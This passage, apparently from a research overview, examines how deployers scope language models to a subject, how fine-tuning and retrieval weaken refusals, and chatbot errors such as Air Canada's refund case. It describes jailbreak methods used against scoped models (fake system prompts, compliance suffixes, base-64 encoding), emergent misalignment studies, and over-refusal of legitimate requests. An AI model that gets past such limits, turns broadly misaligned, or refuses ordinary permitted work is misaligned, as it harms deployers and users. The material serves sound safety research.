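- Preference training: the model trains on pairs of replies, one marked as better. The correct answer is better for in-domain requests, and the refusal is better for the rest.
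- Probe: a small separate network takes the general model's internal numbers as input and decides whether the model should answer. The model itself doesn't change.
- Circuit breakers: training disrupts the model's internal processing of off-topic requests, so that it can't write a coherent answer.
- Fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed circuit breakers to stop harmful output. At each layer, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, known as representations. Let r(x) be the original model's representation of a text x, and r′(x) the representation in the model under training. For a text b to block and a text a to keep, training minimises

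c₁ × max(0, cos(r(b), r′(b))) + c₂ × ‖r(a) − r′(a)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term therefore turns the representation of a blocked text away from its original direction, and the second keeps the representation of a permitted text where it was. During training, the weights c₁ and c₂ gradually shift emphasis from the first term to the second.

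Yunis and colleagues used off-topic requests as the texts to block. They limited one model to judging the sentiment of texts, then asked it to write a letter to its younger self. The version with circuit breakers produced a long string of "words" and "TV". A deployer would have to detect such output and show the customer a polite refusal instead.

### Variety matters more than volume

The researchers took most of their requests from a public collection of language tasks, such as summarising news or working out what a described function returns. They usually trained models on 2,048 in-domain and 2,048 off-topic requests and tested them on 256 new ones per category. The table shows two experiments with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. In the first, the domain was six text tasks, including summarising and story writing, and the off-topic training examples were maths and programming. The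 second swapped the two groups. Each cell gives the result of the first experiment, then the second.

| Method | Quality of in-domain answers (0 to 1) | In-domain requests refused | Off-topic requests refused: kinds used in training | Off-topic requests refused: new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 / 0.15 | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 / 0.26 | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
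| Preference training | 0.21 / 0.23 | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Probe | – | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 / 0.14 | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 / 0.27 | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |

The system prompt alone was clearly insufficient here, as it was when the researchers tried Granite-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. But all three are small models from 2024 or earlier. In OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues found that the best models refused over 95% of off-topic questions with only a prompt, so the small models' failures are weak evidence about stronger ones.

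All the trained methods refused nearly every off-topic request of the kinds they had trained on, but they were less reliable on new kinds. In the first experiment, the new requests were quiz questions and general requests such as recipes. The fine-tuned model refused only 28% of them, fewer than with the prompt alone. It had probably learned to refuse maths and code rather than everything outside its six tasks. Some of the general requests may also have been close enough to story writing that answering them was reasonable.

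More varied training examples largely fixed this. Yunis and colleagues used sentiment analysis as the domain and drew the off-topic examples from more and more tasks, keeping the total number of examples constant. Circuit breakers did relatively well when the examples came from few tasks, but fine-tuning was much stronger when they came from several. In a separate test, most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. A courier would therefore do better to collect a few off-topic requests on each of many subjects than thousands on one.

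Circuit breakers were also hard to set up. Small changes in the number of training steps caused large swings in performance, and the best layers to target differed between models. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe when varied examples are available.

Training did not generally damage in-domain answers. Fine-tuning raised the quality score well above the prompt alone, and circuit breakers barely changed it. But for most tasks the score measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, so some of the gain may come from imitating the references' style.

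Training can also set a limit narrower than a whole subject. Yunis and colleagues trained models to summarise news but refuse other kinds of summary. The training methods generally worked when the examples of requests to refuse included those other kinds. In Choi and colleagues' tests, system prompts did badly on requests close to the boundary, so this is one of the stronger arguments for training. But a deployer would have to think of those requests in advance.

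The refusal rates come from a simple detector, which counted a reply as a refusal if a word such as "cannot" or "sorry" appeared in the first 30 characters or, for circuit breakers, if the text kept repeating itself. The detector agreed almost perfectly with human judgement on small samples. But it would also count replies that refuse and then answer anyway, as commercial models often did in Choi and colleagues' tests, so the rates could be somewhat too high.

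### Scoped models under attack

Yunis and colleagues then tried to jailbreak the scoped versions of Mistral-7B, changing only the user's message. Some attacks added a false system prompt that permitted the off-topic task, began with a harmless in-domain exchange, or ended the request with "Sure, here's a response to your request:". In another, a second model rewrote the request repeatedly until it worked. This attack took a lot of compute, so they tried it on only ten requests per category.

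Fine-tuning and the system prompt both did poorly against jailbreaks. The fine-tuned models had trained on six varied kinds of off-topic request, and this variety made fine-tuning the best choice for ordinary requests, but it evidently doesn't protect against jailbreaks. Circuit breakers did better, both alone and after fine-tuning. The probe also did better, though it refused more legitimate requests. Yunis and colleagues conclude that none of the methods came close to perfect.

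One attack encoded the request in base-64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. It seemed to get past every method, but the replies were mostly invalid code or generic text such as "Hello world!". Counting bypassed refusals would therefore overstate how much off-topic help a user could get.

The researchers offer a partial explanation for the differences. Fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's representations only near the end of the text, while circuit breakers changed them throughout, which may leave an attacker fewer ways around the change. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

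Circuit breakers had looked stronger against harmful requests, their original use. Zou and colleagues reported that the method cut Mistral-7B's compliance from 77% to 10%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) found that Zou and colleagues may have overestimated the method's robustness. Yunis and colleagues suggest that limiting a model to a subject may also be harder than separating safe requests from unsafe ones.

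### The price of refusing more

A deployer can always stop more off-topic answers by refusing more requests, but some of those requests will be legitimate. Suppose a bot receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are off topic and of a kind absent from its training. The rates from the first experiment would give:

| Method | Off-topic requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56 | 98 |
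| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 108 | 686 |
| Probe | 182 | 1,862 |

Adding circuit breakers would stop 52 more off-topic answers and turn away 588 more customers. That is a bad trade for a parcel bot, where an off-topic answer might be a recipe, but it could be a good one for a toy that might otherwise tell a child where to find knives.

The measured increase in refusals also depends on which legitimate requests the testers choose. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers raised Llama-3 8B's refusals of ordinary chat requests from 2.2% to 6.2%. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on harmless prompts, some of which resemble harmful ones, such as a question about the harmful effects of meth. On one set of these, refusals rose from 14% to 52% with circuit breakers, 57% with fine-tuning and 41% with preference training. The choice of test probably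 explains much of the gap between the two circuit-breaker results, but not all of it, because the two papers also used different training examples.

Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to keep harmless borderline prompts apart from harmful ones. Their version refused 29% of the same harmless prompts and resisted attacks about as well as ordinary circuit breakers. Their work concerns harmful requests, not off-topic ones, but a deployer could try the same approach with legitimate requests that sound off topic. *Steering to Say No* (2026) presents a method for making image-reading models refuse out-of-scope questions, and uses a score that weighs correct refusals against mistaken ones.

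### A limit that holds for every prompt

Tests like these cover only the attacks the researchers tried. Emde and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would also hold against attacks nobody has invented yet.

Let L(y|x) be the probability that a model L replies to the prompt x with exactly the text y. Let F be the set of forbidden replies, meaning off-topic replies that the deployer wants to prevent. (Meaningless text can stay out of F, since it helps nobody.) An atomic certificate for a reply y is a number ε_y such that

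L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every possible prompt x.

A domain certificate is a single number ε that works as this limit for every y in F.

For an ordinary language model, the only known limit on a reply's probability across all prompts is 1, which guarantees nothing, because some prompt might make that reply nearly certain. Emde and colleagues therefore add a small second model, the guide G, which they train from scratch on in-domain text alone. The guide assigns each reply a probability G(y) without receiving the prompt, so a user can't change G(y) by rewording the request.

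Their algorithm, VALID, is an adaptation of a method that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). It has four steps:

1. The large model L writes a reply y, which is N_y tokens long.
2. The software calculates log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)), which is large when L considers the reply much more likely than G does.
3. If the result is at most k × N_y, the user receives the reply. The deployer chooses k.
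4. Otherwise the software discards the reply and L tries again. After T failed tries, the bot abstains.

Multiplying k by the length keeps long replies from failing the test just because small differences per token add up. With k = 2, for example, a reply passes only if L's probability per token is, on average, at most four times G's.

The guarantee follows in a few lines. Let M be the whole system. M returns y on try t only if every earlier try failed, L wrote y this time, and y passed the test. Adding up the tries gives

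M(y|x) = Σ P(all tries before t failed) × L(y|x) × A(y), for t = 1 to T,

where A(y) is 1 if y passes the test for this prompt and 0 if it doesn't. If y fails, M never returns it. If y passes, then the test itself ensures that L(y|x) ≤ 2^(k N_y) × G(y). The probability that all earlier tries failed is at most 1, and there are T terms, so

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(k N_y) × T × G(y).

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same for every prompt.

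### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose a parcel bot uses k = 2 and T = 5, and consider two replies of 20 tokens each. Each reply can pass only if its log-ratio is at most 2 × 20 = 40.

The first reply explains how to reschedule a delivery. L gives it a probability of 0.5 per token and G gives it 0.25. The log-ratio is 20 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 20, so the reply passes. The upper limit on its probability is 2^40 × 5 × 0.25^20 = 5. A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit doesn't restrict the reply, which the bot should be free to give.

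The second reply explains how to commit tax fraud. L again gives it 0.5 per token, but G, which has trained only on text about parcels, gives it 0.01. The log-ratio is 20 × log₂(0.5/0.01) ≈ 113, so the reply fails. Its upper limit is

2^40 × 5 × 0.01^20 ≈ 5.5 × 10^(−28).

A user might try to force this reply by telling the bot to repeat it word for word. That could bring L(y|x) close to 1, but it would also raise the log-ratio to about 133, so the reply would still fail. The reply would pass only if the prompt made L very unlikely to write it.

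### What the guarantee costs

A smaller k gives tighter limits but rejects more legitimate replies. Emde and colleagues measured this tradeoff most fully for medical questions. They used Llama-3 8B as the large model and trained the guide, which had 184 million parameters, on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research. They used answers to general-knowledge questions to represent the forbidden replies.

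With one try per request, VALID had to reject 15% of legitimate replies to achieve a domain certificate of ε = 10^(−5) over these forbidden ones. Allowing five tries roughly halved the rejection rate at many settings and made the upper limit only five times higher. The deployer needs more computing power for this, since the large model may have to write up to five replies per request.

The researchers also tested how many medical questions the system could still answer. A question counted as answered only if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the correct written answer. Llama alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA's test questions. With VALID, the score fell to 66.7% at ε = 10^(−5) and 47.7% at ε = 10^(−10).

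Performance fell much more on medical questions from MMLU, the exam collection that OffTopicEval also uses. The system scored 65% at one loose setting but 37.1% at ε = 1, where the certificate guarantees nothing. The questions were about medicine, but they differed from the research questions in the guide's training data, and the guide gave many of the correct answers a low probability. A courier that trained its guide on official help pages could have the same problem with customers who write in slang.

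A small model trained only on parcels would have little ability outside that subject, but it may also handle parcels less well than a large model would. Emde and colleagues tested this tradeoff with an artificial number-sorting task. A small model trained only on that task produced valid output 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a larger model trained on several tasks. VALID uses its small model only to recognise in-domain text, which is easier than writing it well.

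### Many replies, each with its own limit

Emde and colleagues informally describe domain certification as a limit on the probability of any output outside the domain, but the theorem limits the probability of each output separately. Tax-fraud advice can be worded in countless ways, and any of them would serve a user who wants it, so the limit on the probability that the bot gives such advice is the sum of the limits on all those wordings.

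The researchers imagine a bot that handles 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and suggest a certificate of roughly ε = 10^(−9) for a deployer that could tolerate one forbidden reply a year. This works if the deployer forbids only one specific reply. But the limit applies to each forbidden reply separately, so with a list of 1,000, the guarantee permits up to about 315 forbidden replies a year. The real number could be far lower, but the certificate wouldn't prove it.

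For the invented parcel bot, the limits on all forbidden 20-token replies add up to

2^40 × 5 × G(F),

where G(F) is the total probability that the guide assigns to those replies. To keep the total below 1 in 1,000, G(F) would have to be less than about 2 × 10^(−16), which is far too small to verify by sampling. For longer replies, the multiplier 2^(k N_y) is larger still. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total, because F is too large to list and hard to define. They certify the system on a finite sample of forbidden replies instead.

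Other methods do address the total, but for one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates upper and lower limits on the combined probability of all replies that satisfy a chosen condition. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar for harmful replies, whose exact total is impossible to calculate in general because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. VALID covers every prompt, but only one reply at a time. Neither approach gives a full guarantee against off-topic answers, which would have to cover all replies to all prompts.

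Much of VALID's protection probably comes from its ordinary accuracy as a filter. At the setting that best separated the two kinds of medical test data, it rejected 99% of the off-topic replies and 1% of the legitimate ones. This was measured on existing texts without an attacker, so it is weaker evidence than a proof. *SCOPE* (2026) takes a statistical approach that suits such filters, using a stream of requests to gather evidence that a detector reliably rejects off-topic ones. Its evidence was strongest for broad and moderate changes of subject, so requests close to the boundary may remain the hardest to certify.

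### What scoping and certification miss

The guide also doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't take the question into account. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when a user asks how often to file a report. The same reply would be terrible advice on how often to shower, but the guide would give it the same probability. The researchers suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. Very short replies are a general weakness, and they left replies of fewer than 10 tokens out of much of their medical analysis.

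False answers within the domain are a larger gap. "Your parcel is insured" and "Your parcel is not insured" use the same vocabulary, and a small guide model might assign them about the same probability. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and so probably can't align a model. Scoping doesn't prevent false answers either, though fine-tuning on correct examples may make them rarer.

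Both approaches can also let through harmful requests within the domain. Someone might ask a medical bot how much of a drug would be fatal, or ask a parcel bot to help write a false claim for a lost package. A perfectly scoped model would answer both, and a guide trained on medical or parcel text might well give the answers a high probability. The deployer still needs the underlying model to recognize such requests as harmful and refuse them. Yunis and colleagues measured refusals by subject and did not test whether scoping had weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, as fine-tuning sometimes does.

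## How specialised training and retrieval affect safety

Yunis and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse questions outside their subject, but deployers also fine-tune models to improve their answers within it. A model trained on medical or telecom questions usually answers more of them correctly, but it often also becomes more willing to answer harmful requests, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Giving a model harmless documents to work from can have the same effect.

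### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Refusal seems to depend on a small number of directions in a model's internal representations. To find one, researchers give the model harmful and harmless prompts and average its representations of each kind. At a given layer, the refusal direction is

r = μ − ν,

where μ is the average for harmful prompts and ν the average for harmless ones. If r really controls refusal, removing it should make the model answer harmful prompts, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

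If no fine-tuning example calls for a refusal, nothing in the training protects the model's refusal mechanism, and changes that help with the task can overwrite it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2 7B with a version fine-tuned on medical data. In the medical version, harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. The layer examined also produced about a quarter less refusal signal, mostly because earlier layers passed it a weaker input.

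Researchers dispute part of this account. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that safety is concentrated in a small part of the model's parameter space, but also evidence that this part overlaps with the one that holds general ability. If they overlap, a deployer may not be able to protect the model's refusals without affecting its other skills.

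Refusals can also be shallow, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, such as "I cannot". *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) compared telecom-tuned models with a version that had no safety training. On harmful requests, the models' word choices differed strongly at the start of the reply and then quickly converged. A model with shallow refusals may begin to refuse and then comply.

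### Three models tuned on telecom data

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2 7B on three sets of telecom questions and answers, containing 600,000, 8,000 and 80 examples. They kept a fifth of each set for testing. They sent the models general harmful requests and 125 harmful telecom requests that experts had selected, and used Llama Guard 3, a separate model, to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share classified as unsafe.

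| Model and type of harmful request | Before tuning | 600,000 examples | 8,000 examples | 80 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, telecom | 2.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1, telecom | 5.5% | 22.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-2, telecom | 7.0% | 26.0% | 14.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-2, general | 5.0% | 36.7% | 12.3% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1, general | 11.3% | 27.0% | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen-2, general | 18.2% | 34.5% | 26.3% | 26.6% |

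The training raised accuracy on ordinary telecom questions by roughly 10 to 25 points, but it also increased harmful answers within the telecom domain. Limiting a telecom bot to its subject would not help much, because a request for ways to destroy a mobile phone mast is on topic.

The set of 80 examples did about as much damage as the set of 8,000, even though only 64 of the 80 were used for training and the model was updated just ten times, over five passes in batches of 32. A deployer therefore can't assume that light tuning is safe. Djuhera and colleagues suspect that the tables, lists and formulas in telecom data are part of the cause, because earlier research found that harmless examples in such formats can change a model in much the same way as harmful ones. This is still a hypothesis, because they did not train on the same material with and without the formatting.

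They also tested two telecom models that another group had published. Both gave unsafe answers to about 78% of the general requests in the table, compared with 12% and 7% for the ordinary chat versions. The telecom text may not have removed any safety behaviour, because the other group started from models without safety training and then taught them to chat using data that contained no explicit safety examples. A company that downloads one of these specialist models is probably getting one that never learned to refuse unsafe requests.

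### Other subjects and a medical robot

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found much smaller effects. The study tuned three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data, using four training methods, two versions of the data and three random seeds, for a total of 216 runs. One model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 harmful test requests even before tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall. For the other two, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests not refused by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training, from 1.5% to 11.8%.

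On a truthfulness test built around common misconceptions, Gemma's score fell by between 5.6 and 6.9 points after healthcare and finance training, while Llama 3.2 1B's score rose by about 2 points after legal and finance training.

Seth and colleagues varied the data more widely. They tuned four models on up to five kinds of data and averaged refusal rates over seven tests of harmful requests. Refusals fell in 15 of 16 combinations:

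| Training data | Fall in refusal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maths | 0 to 6 |
| Medical | 16 to 24 |
| Legal | 28 to 36 |
| Programming | 0.3 to 65 |
| Broad general instructions | 26 to 44 |

Narrow training data are evidently not especially dangerous. Training on maths did little damage to safety, while training on a broad collection of everyday instructions did a lot. Programming data hardly affected one model but nearly eliminated refusals in another. Each result comes from a single run, and the company behind the study sells commercial licences for the repair software the study describes, but the differences are too large to dismiss as noise.

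General tests can also miss a problem in the deployer's own field. Seth and colleagues tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it refused none of the requests designed to make it break fair-lending rules. It gave characteristics such as sex or religion as reasons in 96% of its answers to them. The original model was already unfit for this job, having refused only 8.3% of the fair-lending requests and given such reasons in 67% of answers, and training made it somewhat worse. The refusal rates on these requests fit a set of 24, which would mean refusals fell from two to none.

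Medical training might teach a model to recognise medical harm. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested this with a simulated hospital robot. Each model received a description of a patient room, a list of 11 actions the robot could perform and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether the model's reply and planned actions violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

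The researchers compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), and only seven of the 14 did better than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models had lower violation rates, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had higher ones. Google's MedGemma did worse at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion. There are too few pairs to rule out a modest benefit, but a deployer clearly can't assume that a model will refuse to harm a patient because it is labelled "medical".

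### Emergent misalignment

In the studies above, training on ordinary data mostly made models less likely to refuse. Emergent misalignment is a different effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to complete code insecurely. The model then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Such models can still refuse direct harmful requests, so a test that only counts refusals might not detect the change.

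Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even when the researchers trained only a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest additions that fine-tuning can make to a model.

These experiments used deliberately harmful training data, so they don't show that training a medical or financial bot on sound advice is unsafe. The risk for a deployer is that bad advice gets into the training data unnoticed, for example from old support chats or web forums.

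Such a problem could be hard to detect. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier research in which mixing in other data, or later training on harmless examples, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the training data. This is especially bad for a narrow product, because most of its customers' questions resemble the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the misalignment varied from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted where it would appear.

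The cause is unsettled. One explanation is that different kinds of bad data push a model in a similar internal direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) supports this, reporting that three of the five components most strongly linked to misalignment were in the same places in every tuned model. In related work on "persona vectors", internal directions that correspond to character traits, training on incorrect maths solutions increased a model's tendency towards evil, even though the solutions themselves were harmless.

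*Knowingly Wrong*, from November 2026, builds on the maths result and argues that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. If so, deployers would have to check training data for errors as well as harm. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also from November 2026, calls the cause contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in answer length largely explained the improvement. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned again.

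### Retrieval from harmless documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can make a model's answers less safe, even though it leaves the model's parameters alone and so can't overwrite refusals. An, Zhang and Dredze, researchers at the financial data company Bloomberg, tested this in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025). They sent 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. When they supplied the paragraphs, they told the models to answer only from them. They used Llama Guard 2 to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe answers.

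Some of the paragraphs contained harmful information, but 94.7% of the sets did not. The table separates the two cases for five of the models.

| Model | Unsafe answers without retrieval | With harmless paragraphs | With at least one harmful paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
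| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

For Llama-3 8B, the overall rate with retrieval was

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%,

and harmless paragraphs accounted for about 82% of the unsafe answers. Removing every harmful document would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of them. Gemma's low rate is misleading, because it was poor at using documents and also refused 22% of harmless questions that it should have been able to answer.

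An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers that models gave after being shown harmless paragraphs. In some, the models misused the material, for example by turning a text about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, they added dangerous details from their own knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly involves questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. A single paragraph was enough to change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse.

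A narrow product, such as a courier's assistant, retrieves from a collection with a much smaller range of subjects than Wikipedia. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) comes closer to that situation. It tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Unsafe answers were most common when the documents included the answer. With documents on the same topic but without the answer, three models were about as safe as with no documents or safer, one was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5 7B was clearly less safe. Overall, the models behaved most safely with random documents.

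The risk from retrieval therefore probably depends on how close the harmful request is to the deployer's subject. If someone asks a courier's bot about explosives, the search will return essentially random documents, which may make a dangerous answer less likely. But a pharmacy's approved leaflets may well contain the fatal dose that a user asks its bot about. The courier's bot may also decline only because it can't find the answer, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that this should not count as true safety.

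### Repairs and their side effects

The simplest repair is to mix harmful questions with proper refusals into the training data. Djuhera and colleagues added 2,500 such examples to the set of 600,000. Llama-2 then gave unsafe answers to 5.5% of harmful telecom requests, compared with 28.0% without the added examples, and its accuracy on telecom questions was unchanged. They also tried SafeMERGE, which is applied after training. It finds the layers whose changes depart most from the direction of safety training and blends them with the same layers of a safe model. This lowered the rate to 3.5% and barely reduced accuracy. But they did not check whether the repaired models refused harmless requests more often.

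Chhabra and colleagues' repair, SPECTRA, puts the original model's refusal direction back into the tuned model without further training. If h is a layer's output before the repair, the new output is

h′ = h + βr, with β = α (r · Πh).

Here r is the original refusal direction, Π keeps only the part of h that is typical of harmful prompts, and α sets the strength. β should be large for a harmful prompt, which pushes the model towards refusal, and close to zero for an ordinary one.

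The repair was tested on five medical, legal and financial models. Success rates for harmful requests in the model's own field fell from 72% to 7% for a finance version of Gemma-2, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for a finance version of Llama-2. Refusal rates for ordinary instructions changed by at most about one percentage point. Before the repair, the three Llama-2 specialists refused every plain harmful request in a general test, so a deployer that tested only plain requests would have seen no problem. Yet a jailbreak that exploits access to the model's parameters worked 31% to 66% of the time, which the repair reduced to between 6% and 47%.

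Repairs can also backfire. When Paramkusham mixed in text from a popular set of "helpful and harmless" conversations, the two models that had refused well refused harmful requests less often, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Most of the added replies were helpful answers, not refusals. A prompt can instead make a model refuse too often. Nakao and Takemoto reminded the 17 least safe models to behave responsibly, which cut violations only from 90% to 85% but made the smaller MedGemma refuse 96% of harmless instructions. In Seth and colleagues' tests on a clinical assistant, one repair at full strength reduced both its refusals of harmful requests and its medical accuracy. A different, calibrated repair raised refusals from 57.5% to 72% without lowering accuracy, but the original rate was 87%.

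Deployers can also limit the side effects of training by choosing examples more carefully, and *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) presents a method for doing this. With medical data, the method reduced the gain in medical accuracy but also reduced the losses on tests of truthfulness and bias.

### Judges that misread tuned models

Most of these figures come from automated judges, and fine-tuning changes how a model writes as well as what it will say. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) warn in *Lost in Refusal* that a judge can confuse the two. They tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. The automated judge Qwen3Guard then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2% before tuning, but found no clear change in English.

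Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them. All three found a rise, but it was only 6 to 10 points, compared with the 14 the judge measured on the same prompts. One of the researchers had also read Korean answers this way and found no clear rise. The share of answers to harmless prompts that the judge flagged also rose by 5.5 points after tuning, which suggests that the judge was reacting partly to style.

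SafeCOMM used a different judge, so this correction doesn't directly apply to its results. But even if only 40% of the measured rise for Llama-2 on harmful telecom requests were real, the rate would still have risen by about 10 points. Automated judges probably overstate the damage in some of these studies, but they probably don't account for all of it.

Cruder methods can produce much larger errors. Paramkusham's software detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but in the first version of his study it missed phrases written with curly apostrophes. As a result, Llama 3.2 1B seemed to answer 70% of harmful requests after training on legal data. The corrected figure was 10%, compared with 8.5% before training.

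Nikkumbh and colleagues also tried to repair the model by adding 47 of the original model's refusals to the training data, with five copies of each. In two runs, the judge flagged about 6% of Korean answers to harmful requests, close to the original rate. But the model refused about 15% of safe English prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 9.6%. Nobody read the repaired model's answers, so some of the improvement could be due to the judge flagging fewer answers that contain explicit refusal phrases.

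### From small open models to commercial products

These results apply most directly to companies that fine-tune small open-weight models. Many other deployers rent a closed model and add a system prompt and retrieval. They don't change the model's parameters, so training can't weaken its refusals, but retrieval still might. In the Bloomberg study, retrieving harmless documents roughly tripled GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed below 1%. Both models date from 2024, so these findings may not hold for current ones.

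The effect of fine-tuning extends beyond small models. Seth and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues with first showing that harmless data could weaken the refusals of what was then a frontier model. But none of the tuning experiments in this section used a leading commercial model from 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown. Models also differ in how safe they are before tuning. In the hospital robot study, the median violation rate was 24% for closed models and 73% for open-weight ones, and newer models generally did better. A commercial product may also have filters that catch what the model fails to refuse.

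A company that fine-tunes a model, or buys a specialised one such as the therapy model Ash, therefore needs safety test results for the finished product. The tests should compare the product with its general counterpart on the same prompts, including harmful requests from the product's field, with its usual documents and filters in place. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend repeating such tests in every language the product serves and having native speakers read a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. In their experiment, an English-only check would have missed most of the damage.

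## Wrong answers inside the domain: airlines, cities and legal research

Most people who use a narrow product ask it harmless questions about its subject. They ask an airline's chatbot about refunds or a city's chatbot about business rules. These chatbots sometimes give wrong answers, and limiting the subjects they cover would not prevent that.

### Air Canada's refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied six days after the bot's reply, but couldn't get a refund.

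The airline learned of the error because Moffatt had kept a screenshot. An employee who received it in February 2023 admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the bot. By then 89 days had passed since Moffatt's conversation, and the bot may have given other customers the same answer before and after it.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check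 one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

People often cite the case as an AI hallucination, but the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the ruling doesn't make clear whether the bot used AI. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the bot worked. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may well have chosen from replies that staff had written, one of which was wrong or out of date. If so, the wrong answer was an editing mistake rather than an alignment failure.

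### The policy that Cursor's bot invented

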